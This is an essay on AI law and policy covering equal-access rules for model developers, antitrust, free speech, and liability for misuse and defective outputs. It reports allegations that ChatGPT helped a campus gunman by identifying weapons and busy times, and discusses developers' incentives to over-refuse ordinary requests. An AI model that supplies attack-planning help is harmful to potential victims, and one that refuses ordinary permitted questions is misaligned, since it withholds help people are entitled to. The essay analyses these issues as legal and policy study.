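- selling a model in a bundle with a product that the customer does not need in order to use it
- favouring affiliated companies when computing power is scarce
- charging customers for switching to another model or for using several at once
- using private business information from a customer's app to compete with that app
- making access to the developer's other products or services depend on any of these practices

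Developers would have to publish all their prices and their policies on refusing service and on service quality. They could still charge more for faster service. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains that the equal-terms rule would apply among customers who buy the same level of service.

The exceptions let a developer refuse companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries or appear on federal sanctions or security lists. Developers may also comply with other laws and court orders. The last exception, for malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity and security incidents, is badly worded. Read literally, the draft would not "require" a developer to protect against such activity, but the researchers clearly meant to permit such protection. Even with better wording, it would be hard to decide how far a developer bound to equal treatment may go in refusing dangerous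 users.

The draft would therefore impose a conditional duty to serve. A developer that sells access to one business would have to sell it to similar businesses on similar terms. A developer that keeps its model for its own use would not have to offer access to anyone, because the draft has no equivalent of the neighbouring section of the 1934 Act that obliges carriers to provide service on reasonable request.

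Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. It probably would have made Anthropic's position much harder, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to belong to OpenAI was not "similarly situated" to other customers, or that refusing to supply a direct competitor was reasonable. The draft mentions customers affiliated with the developer but not customers affiliated with its rivals, so if legislators want to protect companies in Windsurf's position, they should say so in the text.

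The definition of a foundation model also needs to be narrower. It includes any AI component that uses statistical techniques to turn inputs into outputs, which would cover an email spam filter. There is no minimum company size either, so a startup with a dozen customers would have the same duties as Google. An earlier Senate bill against self-preferencing by technology platforms would have applied only to companies that federal agencies had designated.

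A ban on discrimination does not limit the price itself. If a developer charged its own coding tool and an independent tool the same very high price for access, only the independent company would lose money, because the developer would be paying itself. Narechania and Sitaraman note that regulators of older industries sometimes set prices directly for similar reasons. They also regard equal-access rules as possibly second best to "structural separation", which would bar a company from the second line of business. Congress did this in 1906 when it stopped railroads from carrying most goods that they had a stake in. Separation is easier to check, because an inspector can easily see whether a company sells an app. It is much harder to discover that the company's own app gets slightly quicker answers, and a customer who notices may be afraid to report its supplier.

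The draft does not mention who pays when a model hurts somebody. In the wrong-dose example, the developer would have to offer the health-app firm the same terms as similar firms, but the injured subscriber's claims against either company would not change. Narechania and Sitaraman even suggest, as one possible policy, making model providers liable for downstream uses, which could force them to screen their users. Supporters of an equal-access rule still have to take a position on liability.

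### Shifting market shares and open models

Ramzanali and Rajan report that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The figures come from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm with a financial interest in Anthropic. Dataconomy describes Menlo as a major investor that led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and joined a later one, which valued the company at $61.5 billion.

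Other counts rank the companies differently. The a16z survey *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' AI spending, though Anthropic and Google were gaining. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm behind the survey, has invested in OpenAI. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, found that one small OpenAI model accounted for 24% of use on its platform over a year, compared with 2% for Anthropic's most popular model. More recently, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reported that spending data from the corporate card company Ramp showed American businesses shifting back towards OpenAI.

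These sources measure different things, and none establishes which company is ahead. They are more consistent in showing that only a few companies matter. The 15 most used models on Langfuse's list all came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Critics can reply that the leader keeps changing. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI had half of the business market at the end of 2023. In its 2024 report, quoted by Willison (2024), Menlo put OpenAI at 34% and said that Anthropic had doubled its share to 24%, as some companies switched to a Claude model that was then the best available. By mid-2025, Menlo estimated that Anthropic led with 32% and OpenAI had fallen to 25%. If customers can leave this quickly, a developer that treats them badly will lose business.

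Ramzanali and Rajan answer that the market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has a monopolist's power for the months after a major release. They add that a short lead can turn into lasting control, especially if models become able to improve themselves. The claim about lasting control is speculation, but the Windsurf case fits the serial monopoly claim fairly well, since some users left when Claude disappeared even though Windsurf had other models. A change of leader also does little to help an app maker if every likely leader sells a competing app. Menlo's figures for the three largest developers add up to 77% in mid-2025 and 88% at the end of the year, although the earlier figures measured usage and the later ones spending.

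Competition gave Windsurf some protection, because it could immediately offer its users Gemini instead. A developer that cuts off an app maker for no good reason sends business to its rivals. That should discourage much petty discrimination, but it would not have deterred Anthropic, which expected Windsurf to join a rival anyway.

Companies can also avoid depending on a developer for continued access by running their own copy of a model with openly released weights. Ng expects recent restrictions to push businesses and governments towards such models. His letter also describes a cut-off that a neutrality law would not have prevented, in which Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for everyone in response to US government restrictions on its export.

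Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will be enough. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires permission for apps with more than 700 million users, and companies that run open models at scale usually rent computers from the same few cloud providers. The licence limit affects almost no startups. The dependence on cloud providers is more serious, but it is mainly a reason to regulate cloud computing. In practice, an app maker cares whether an open model does the job nearly as well as a closed one. Businesses had not moved to open models in large numbers by mid-2025, when Menlo estimated that Llama had 9% of the market and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had 1%.

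There is little evidence so far that discrimination by developers has reduced innovation. Ramzanali and Rajan report that about half the startups in two recent groups at Y Combinator, a well-known startup investor, were building AI applications. Their case for acting now is mostly that developers have the motive and the means to discriminate, and that the motive strengthens as they sell more applications. This is a reasonable argument for a modest rule, but a handful of disputes, most involving one developer, do not establish a general pattern.

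### Why antitrust law would probably not help

American antitrust law forbids companies to abuse a monopoly, but it rarely makes them deal with competitors, so a new statute may still be necessary. In a 2009 case, independent internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices to use its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them at all.

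Some lower courts have recognised an "essential facilities" doctrine, under which a monopolist must share a facility that competitors need and cannot practicably duplicate, if sharing is feasible. Narechania and Sitaraman think a foundation model might qualify. But the Supreme Court has never adopted the doctrine, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) it warned that compulsory sharing can weaken the incentive to build such facilities.

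Windsurf's best precedent would have been *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a ski company that ran three of the four mountains in Aspen lost an antitrust case after it stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. Anthropic also ended an apparently profitable arrangement. But Windsurf would first have had to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power, and courts seldom find such power in a company with less than half the market. Even on Menlo's figures, Anthropic had 40% of it.

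Opponents of regulation can fairly ask why a company without a monopoly should have a monopolist's duties. Reason's *Will Antitrust Policy Smother the Power of AI?* goes further and suggests that AI, if left alone, could help small firms compete with the technology giants. One reply is that mobile telephone companies compete hard with each other and still may not turn away a customer for holding offensive views, as Volokh (2021) points out in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* Speed also matters, because an antitrust case can take years, whereas Windsurf had a few days to replace its main model. Such a case also binds only the company that loses it.

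### Free speech and politically neutral models

A developer could also challenge a neutrality law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make private parties spread speech they object to. Volokh relied on three Supreme Court decisions that let the government require a shopping mall to admit people handing out leaflets, cable systems to carry local television stations, and universities to admit military recruiters. Newspapers, however, have a First Amendment right to reject letters. Volokh concluded that a law could plausibly require social media platforms to host posts regardless of viewpoint, but could not control what they recommend.

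The Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas social media laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated choosing and arranging the posts in a feed such as Facebook's as protected expression. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives, but the majority held that a state may not interfere with private speech to produce a better balance of views. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined how the laws would affect other services, such as private messaging.

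A law that made Anthropic sell to Windsurf would be much easier to defend than the Texas law. Its purpose would be fair competition among software companies, and it would leave Anthropic free to decide how Claude answers. The cable rules survived because they were meant to preserve local broadcasting and competition, and Kagan distinguished them from the Texas law on that ground.

The proposal is harder to defend when a developer objects to a customer's message. Volokh cites section 202 of the 1934 Act, which Ramzanali and Rajan copied, for the rule that Verizon cannot cancel the Ku Klux Klan's recruiting line. But Verizon only transmits the Klan's words, while a foundation model might write them, which would give its developer a strong argument that the law was making it speak. Courts have yet to settle whether a model's output is its developer's speech. In a separate opinion in *Moody*,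 Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform that leaves its moderation to an AI model is making an expressive choice. Congress could largely avoid the problem by allowing developers to refuse certain kinds of content as long as they apply the same published rules to everyone. The draft seems to assume something like this, since it requires developers to publish their policies on denying service.

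Some politicians want models themselves to be politically neutral, which is a different demand from equal terms for customers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A law that imposed the same standard on every model, not just those the government buys for its own use, would conflict with *Moody*, because it would aim to change the mix of opinions that the public receives. Under Ramzanali and Rajan's proposal, a developer could sell a model with a strong political slant, as long as firms making campaign software for Democrats and for Republicans could buy it on the same terms.

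## The case for not holding developers liable for what users do

A law requiring developers to serve everyone on equal terms would not settle who pays when a customer misuses a model. One view is that the customer alone should pay, unless the developer meant to help. If someone uses a model to defraud a pensioner, for example, that person would be liable for the fraud and the company that trained the model would not. People who hold this view need not regard developers as carriers, and they can still want a developer to pay when its model fails in ordinary use.

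### Why a model often cannot recognise misuse

The technical argument comes largely from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*. They use the example of phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a link to a fake website. The email might mention only an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a document. The fraud is in the website, which the model has no access to. To reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails, including honest marketing.

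Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about general laboratory work, so a model that could never help such a person would have to refuse every question about bioengineering. They conclude that most defences belong where attackers use the output. For instance, an email scanner can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.

They acknowledge some limits to their argument. They exempt content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they accept that studying the model makes sense when people rely too much on flawed medical or legal advice. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to blanket statements about where safeguards belong, but the two positions are not very different.

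The phishing example also depends on the model only producing text. If a model drafts the email, builds the fake website and sends out the link, it has access to most of the evidence of phishing.

A developer that hosts its model can also review a user's requests together. Narayanan and Kapoor expect misuse to be much easier to catch afterwards, by reviewing an account with hundreds of queries, than by having the model judge each query as it arrives. They therefore suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They also think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the social cost of misuse, since they profit from the good uses, though they saw no legal way to enforce this. The essay's ending therefore doesn't support full immunity.

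### What investors want

The venture capital firm a16z argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that past laws applied to the browsers and websites people used directly, not to the technical protocols underneath them. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, also from a16z, turns this into a legal rule under which courts would presume that users are liable for outputs they prompted. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption if the responsibility clearly lay with the developer, for example because it had intentionally designed a product to do wrong regardless of what the user wanted.

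The firm mainly worries about what developers would do to avoid lawsuits. It describes an app that blocks illegal content by default but that a persistent user can manipulate into producing it. To bring that risk close to zero, the provider might block whole subjects, require structured prompts or give more generic answers. Everyone else would get a worse tool because of a few determined people. Startups would be least able to afford the lawsuits, and developers would have a reason not to release weights openly.

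a16z, itself an investor in OpenAI, offers examples of this effect rather than measurements. But the worry is reasonable. A developer collects only a small part of the benefit when a model gives someone a frank and useful answer, whereas under broad liability it might pay for most of the harm when somebody misuses one. It would therefore tend to refuse too much.

It is less clear that developers need a presumption in their favour. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer whose model wrote an innocuous email should usually win anyway. The presumption would mostly let it win sooner, before the two sides exchange evidence. That matters a great deal to a startup without a lawyer, but some plaintiffs would lose before they could find out what the developer's staff had known.

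### The Florida State University shooting

A shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that six others were wounded. The accused gunman, a student, Phoenix Ikner, pleaded not guilty.

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in May 2026. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT over several months, in which he said he was lonely and depressed, asked about suicide and discussed earlier school shootings. ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist, but it also identified guns from photographs he uploaded and explained how to use them. It gave him a rough number when he asked how many victims a school shooting needed to make the national news and, when he asked what time the student union was busiest,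 told him weekday lunchtimes. On the day of the attack, which began just before noon, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university.

Joshi argues that any thinking person who had seen all of these conversations would have concluded that the user was planning an attack, and that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to send the conversations to a human reviewer. She also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. Her account of the chats supports this allegation less well than her first claim, because the answers she quotes at length are factual and do not urge violence.

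The exact wording could matter a lot. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say ChatGPT advised Ikner on the place and time with the most potential victims. That would be far more damning than telling a student when a building is busy, but the question Joshi quotes does not mention victims.

Other suits followed. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) and the *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), both filed in July, also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. In August, a survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, as Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes the state's civil suit, which alleges that ChatGPT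 is a public nuisance.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting* adds that the company volunteered information to the police after identifying an account it believed was Ikner's.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI filed two motions asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suits. In the first, against Joshi, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the second, which concerned three suits, its main arguments were that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, so it cannot be a defective one, according to Law360's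 *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

The argument that ChatGPT is not a product would rule out a claim that does not require proof of carelessness. Joshi responds that OpenAI's own website calls ChatGPT a product and that the company distributes uniform copies to a mass market. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she has also told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

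OpenAI's argument about public information is a good defense of any single answer. A library that lends a book about firearms is not liable for a shooting, and a search engine could have told Ikner when the student union was busy. But Joshi's case depends on the combination of questions, which a librarian would probably never have heard from one reader. She alleges that ChatGPT recalled Ikner's recent conversion to Christianity, which suggests it could draw on earlier conversations.

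Florida law may not help OpenAI much either, since the state's Supreme Court recognised in the 2008 anthrax case that a business can have a duty to guard against other people's crimes. That case involved anthrax, though, which is much more obviously dangerous than information about a student union's opening hours.

OpenAI would find it harder to say that it could not have known of the danger in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an attacker killed eight people in February 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's staff flagged the attacker's conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders refused, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. In December OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the suits over the shooting. It argued that it does not have the duty that psychotherapists in some states have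 to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures suggest that the safeguards often worked, but also that OpenAI's systems could detect that something was wrong with this user. The argument that a toolmaker should be protected because it cannot tell good users from bad ones does not apply to a user its staff have already identified.

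### Immunities that already exist

American and European law already protects several kinds of business from liability for their customers' wrongs. Section 230 bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A website therefore keeps its immunity when it selects, edits or removes users' posts, but has none for what it writes itself.

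In 1998, the US Congress enacted a narrower rule for conduits in copyright law. An internet provider does not owe damages for pirated material that passes through its network if somebody else started the transmission, an automatic process carried it, and the provider neither chose the recipients nor changed the content. The provider must also have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. The EU protects a "mere conduit" on similar conditions, now set out in the Digital Services Act of 2022, but its rule covers all kinds of illegal content. Courts can still order the provider to stop an infringement.

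Two US Supreme Court decisions also protect suppliers by limiting what counts as helping a wrongdoer. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of one of the 39 people killed by a gunman acting for Islamic State at an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute, because the group had used their services to recruit and raise money. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the statute required conscious and culpable participation in the attack. The companies knew in general that the group used their platforms, but they had treated it like any other user. The Court pointed out that we do not normally blame a mobile phone company for a drug deal that its customers arrange by phone.

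In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, many notices about subscribers who shared pirated songs. Cox left many of these subscribers connected, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it, but knowledge of the infringement is not enough. Cox won even though it had earlier lost the protection of the conduit rule for not properly enforcing its policy on repeat infringers, so a company without an immunity may still not be liable.

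These decisions would help a developer accused of aiding and abetting a crime, as the Tumbler Ridge families accuse OpenAI of doing. They are less useful against a negligence claim, which does not require intent. The Court in *Taamneh* also stressed how passive the platforms had been, and it did not rule out claims against a business that provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods. A chatbot that answers an attacker's questions one by one is less passive than a platform that leaves the attacker's posts online.

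Gun companies have the broadest protection. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Congress passed it after cities sued the industry over the cost of gun violence. A victim can still sue a dealer who supplied a gun to someone they should have known was likely to hurt people, or a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School relied on the marketing exception when they sued Remington, whose insurers agreed in 2022 to pay $73 million. The Act also allows some suits over defective guns, but it treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the only cause of the injury, which rules out most claims about design.

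### A model writes its own answers

The internet immunities are hard to apply to a model because the model composes its output. A telephone company carries its callers' words and a website displays its users' posts, but when someone asks ChatGPT a question, no third party writes the reply. Joshi's lawyers expected OpenAI to invoke Section 230 and argued in advance that the company is itself responsible for creating ChatGPT's answers. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that poetry or polemics generated by AI would fall outside the immunity, and the two politicians who wrote Section 230 have taken the same view. Even a16z notes that the statute does not protect content a platform created in whole or in part.

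The conduit rules fit even less well. American law defines telecommunications as transmitting information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content", and the copyright and EU rules also exclude a provider that modifies what it carries. Customers pay for a model to take in one piece of text and return a different one.

One reply is that the user supplies the content by writing the prompt. If someone types out a false accusation and asks a model to improve the grammar, the accusation is still the user's. American courts have used roughly similar reasoning to extend Section 230 to "neutral tools". In a 2008 case about a flatmate-finding website, a federal appeals court held that the site had no immunity for compulsory questions about users' sex and whether they had children, but was immune for what users typed into an open text box. In 2016 another appeals court protected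 Google after its software, which had cut text from a web page but added none, produced a search result that seemed to connect a man called Colin O'Kroley with indecency involving a child.

This reply works fairly well when a model translates or corrects a user's text, but badly when it answers an open question. Someone who asks when a building is busiest contributes only the question. Every word in Google's search result came from somebody's web page, whereas a model can produce an accusation that nobody has ever made. Treating the people who wrote the training text as the third parties does not help much, because an invented fact does not come from any of them.

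Developers can also make a free speech argument. The free speech group FIRE did so in the suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) contends that assembling words into an intelligible message is speech, whatever technology someone uses. But if a model's output is its developer's speech, the developer can hardly claim under Section 230 that the words came from "another" provider. It could avoid this contradiction by relying instead on the user's right to receive information.

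The First Amendment does not protect all help with a crime, however. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of *Hit Man*, an instruction manual that a contract killer had followed. Unlike OpenAI, the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers.

A better reply is that the model does write its own answers, but this doesn't settle who should be liable. Gun makers design their guns, and Congress still protected them from lawsuits over gun crimes because someone else chooses to commit the crime. By the same reasoning, whoever carried out the shooting is responsible for it, even though OpenAI made the answers that Ikner received. Courts could not easily reach this result from the text of Section 230, but a legislature could enact it.

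The comparison with guns works better for developers that post their models' weights online than for those that host their models. A gun maker loses track of a gun once it leaves the factory, much as a developer loses track of weights it has posted. A developer that hosts its model takes part in every use and can stop serving a user. An AI version of the gun statute would therefore need an exception for developers that keep serving someone they should know is dangerous. That exception could cover the allegations about Tumbler Ridge.

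### Proposals for partial immunity

Most proposals before legislators are narrower than the gun statute. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its model to serve a client and something goes wrong. To qualify, the developer would have to publish documents describing the model's abilities, limits and intended behaviour, tell professionals about the model's known failures, and not have acted recklessly.

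The RISE Act has a sensible basis. Professionals are trained to check an answer and usually carry insurance, so an injured client can still sue someone able to pay damages. But this reasoning depends on professionals being able to spot mistakes that look plausible, which becomes harder as models get better than they are at the task.

SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in 2026, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability when a model contributes to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

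The argument that the user is the real wrongdoer supports only part of the Illinois bill, which would also shield developers when a model causes harm on its own. The bill would protect careless developers in the cases where the most people get hurt. American law also caps liability for nuclear accidents, but it requires operators to arrange financial cover for victims, and the Illinois bill has no comparable fund.

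In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Such a law could end cases like Joshi's, which rests on Florida law, if "penalise" includes private suits for damages. Her case could continue if the word covers only state fines and prosecutions.

a16z suggests several limits on damages as well. Legislators could cap the amount, set a deadline for claims that runs from a product's release, and make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. The last rule could matter most to victims. If a jury put 90% of the blame on an attacker with no money, the victim could collect only a tenth of the damages from the developer. One of a16z's models for these limits is the federal programme for vaccine injuries, but that programme also pays injured people from a fund, which a cap by itself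 would not do.

### Applying the argument to the wrong dose

Nobody in the health-app example intended any misuse. Read literally, a16z's presumption would make the subscriber responsible for an output she prompted, although the firm clearly has lawbreakers in mind and accepts that medicine may need special rules. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude mistaken medical advice from their argument.

Most of the partial immunities would not apply either. One overdose is far below the threshold in the Illinois bill, and the White House recommendation concerns unlawful conduct. The RISE Act would apply only if a professional had used the model on the patient's behalf. If a doctor had asked the model for the dose and passed it on, the patient could sue the doctor but probably not the developer.

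The case for protecting the developer is strong if the app firm's fine-tuning caused the error, because the developer supplied a sound model that another business spoiled. Ordinary negligence law would probably protect the developer then anyway. If the developer's own training caused the error, there is little case for protection, because no user did anything wrong.

If a court held that the developer had created the answer, the app firm might claim Section 230 immunity by arguing that it had merely displayed information from another content provider. That argument would probably fail if the firm's system prompt or fine-tuning had helped to produce the wrong figure. If a court instead gave both companies immunity, the subscriber would have nobody left to sue, like Alex Lunney, the Boy Scout whom an impostor framed on Prodigy. Section 230 normally lets a victim sue the author, but the subscriber's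 wrong dose has no author apart from the companies that built the model and the app.

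## The case for treating a model as a product

The subscriber who took the wrong dose did not misuse anything, so the arguments about misuse help little in deciding who should compensate her. She could sue the developer for negligence, but she would have to prove that its staff had been careless. If the model counts as a product, she could argue instead that it was defective.

### From an exploding bottle to a trained model

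Lawyers usually trace this kind of claim to a concurring opinion in the California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles into a refrigerator when one burst and cut deep into her hand. Another employee threw the pieces away, and Escola admitted that she could not point to any specific mistake by the bottling company. She still won, because the majority let the jury infer that the company had been careless, given that sound bottles do not normally explode and only the company had filled and inspected this one.

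Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the reasoning roundabout. If a jury may infer negligence however much evidence of care a company produces, he wrote, the company is already liable without negligence, and courts should openly admit it. He thought manufacturers should pay because they can foresee and prevent hazards that the public cannot. They can also insure against injuries and spread the cost across their prices, whereas a single injury may ruin the person who suffers it. An injured customer can hardly dispute a company's account of a factory she has never seen, and advertising has taught her to trust the brand instead of checking the goods. Traynor would have held the manufacturer liable only for injuries that arose from normal and proper use and were traceable to the product as it reached the market.

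The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* relies on similar reasoning. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, offered it to state legislatures as a model bill in July 2026. According to the bill's findings, developers have practically exclusive access to the design choices, training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. The findings also state that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test the model.

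Traynor's point about evidence applies well to AI. The subscriber cannot see how the developer trained or tested the model, and even an expert would need the company's records. His argument for spreading the cost of injuries also applies, since a developer with millions of customers can add a little to each one's bill. His claim that the maker can foresee hazards is weaker for a general-purpose model. The glass company that made Coca-Cola's bottles tested about one in 600 at nine times the normal pressure, and its engineer called the tests "pretty near" infallible. Nobody has a comparable test for everything people might ask a model, but a developer can easily foresee questions about the dose of a common medicine.

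In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, New York University law professor Sharkey (2024) compares AI to prescription drugs. A company tests a drug on a limited group before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and some side effects appear only after a much larger and more varied population has taken it. The threat of lawsuits gives the company a reason to keep looking for side effects and report them to the FDA, which can then demand new warnings. Sharkey thinks lawsuits could do the same for AI while regulators are still learning what to require, and wants both lawsuits and regulation in the long run. The drug example offers limited reassurance because drug companies already have to run trials, while AI developers mostly have no similar duty. Without one, a developer might prefer not to look for evidence that a plaintiff could use.

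### Whether a model is a product

The subscriber first has to show that she is suing over a product. Berbari and Laws cite the American Law Institute's 1998 definition, which starts from tangible goods, and note that courts have historically treated software as a service or information. Software could still qualify under the looser test the institute applies to electricity.

Courts exempt services from strict liability mainly to protect professionals such as doctors and architects, who exercise judgement for one client at a time. Sharkey would therefore ask whether the defendant mass-produced the thing in question. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sharkey cites an Ohio court that refused to treat a one-of-a-kind swimming pool as a product because the builder had no mass market over which to spread the cost of injuries. By the same reasoning, off-the-shelf software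 is a product, while custom software is a service. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would be products, since each developer offers the same basic model to everyone. A model fine-tuned on one law firm's documents to imitate its work might be a service.

A model can still be a product even if no two users get the same answers. Cars also perform differently for different drivers, and the subscriber's complaint is about the part of the model that every user shares. A California state court nevertheless refused to treat social media platforms as products, partly because users' experiences of them differed. Mass production, which covers both the developer's model and the health app, is a better reason to call AI a product than the scale of the harm it could cause. Sharkey also suggests that scale justifies the label, but surgery is dangerous and courts still treat it as a service.

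Legislators can settle the matter by statute. The EU has done so for software, although a company's responsibility under its rules depends on its place in the supply chain, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*.

### Whether the model is defective

In American law a product can be defective because of how the company made it, how it designed it, or what it failed to warn about. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of thousands. This category barely fits a model, because every copy is the same, and a copy that gives a wrong dose is exactly what the developer released. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* criticises the American Law Institute for defining even malfunctions as departures from design. The institute assumed that nearly all malfunctions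 come from manufacturing mistakes, which is untrue of software. The article proposes returning to the institute's 1965 rule, which looked at what consumers expected.

Under that older test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The subscriber has a good case, because she asked a health-advice app about a common medicine whose maximum dose is printed on the packet, and most people would expect the app to get that right. The developer might reply that everybody knows AI models make mistakes. It might also argue that its customer was the app firm, which had read the model's documentation and knew not to rely on the model for doses. A court should reject the second argument, because the app's purpose was to give the model's answers to people who had not read the documentation.

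Most American courts now prefer to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, a plaintiff who proves that the design was a substantial factor in her injury wins unless the company proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious the potential harm was, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and that design's cost and disadvantages. The American Law Institute's 1998 version of the test is harder on plaintiffs because they must identify a reasonable alternative design themselves. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted it.

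Suppose the model gives a dangerous figure once in every 50,000 answers about medicines, and checking each figure against a published drug reference would catch nine in ten of these errors for a fraction of a cent per answer. An overdose can kill, so jurors would probably find the unchecked design defective. They might decide differently if the only feasible alternative was a model that refused all questions about medicines. Such a model would have protected the subscriber, but a carer who needed an answer at night would have lost help that is nearly always right.

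### Alternative designs for a trained model

A carmaker can move a fuel tank, but nobody can open a model's weights and correct the line that contains the dose, because no such line exists. An alternative design for a model has to be a change in how the developer trains it or in the software around it. For the wrong dose, the developer could have

- removed unreliable medical pages from the training data or added reliable ones
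- trained the model further to give a dose only when it has a source, and otherwise to refer people to the packet or a pharmacist
- connected the model to a drug database
- added a filter that blocks any figure above the published maximum

The filter and the database are the easiest changes to prove in court. An expert can add them to the same model, ask the subscriber's question a few hundred times, since the model may answer differently each time, and count the wrong answers. Changes to the training are harder to prove because the expert would need the developer's data and a great deal of computing power. To show that the new design is safer, the expert would also have to show that the retrained model had not become worse at something else, such as answering questions about other medicines.

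A competitor's model that gave the right dose at the time would be good evidence that a safer design was feasible. The developer's later version would be weaker evidence, because the company may have discovered the improvement only after the accident.

Ramakrishnan doubts that "design" is the right word for some of these failures. He accepts that a system prompt is part of a model's design, but argues that training is an automated search, so developers discover a model's weights rather than designing them. A harmful tendency may not come from any choice that a jury could compare with an alternative. The real failure may be that the developer tested the model too little and released it without knowing about the tendency.

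This is a fair point about language, but it matters less in a case like the wrong dose, where the subscriber can name a feature that would have prevented the injury and does not have to explain how the model arrived at the figure. Abraham and Sharkey argue more generally in *Untangling AI Liability* that the defective design standard is one way around the "black box" problem. The objection is stronger when testing could have revealed a dangerous tendency that the developer had no known way to remove. The only alternative then is not to release the model, and courts rarely condemn a whole product unless it is very dangerous and has little value.

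### Warnings and causes

The subscriber can also argue that the developer failed to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" probably would not be enough if the developer knew that its model often confused adult and child doses, because nobody could tell from the notice which answers to check. The developer would also have to warn the app firm, which is better able to act. Manufacturers can have a duty to warn about dangers they discover after the sale, and a developer that hosts its model keeps receiving evidence about how it behaves. Even a good warning generally does not excuse a company for leaving out a safety feature it could reasonably have built in.

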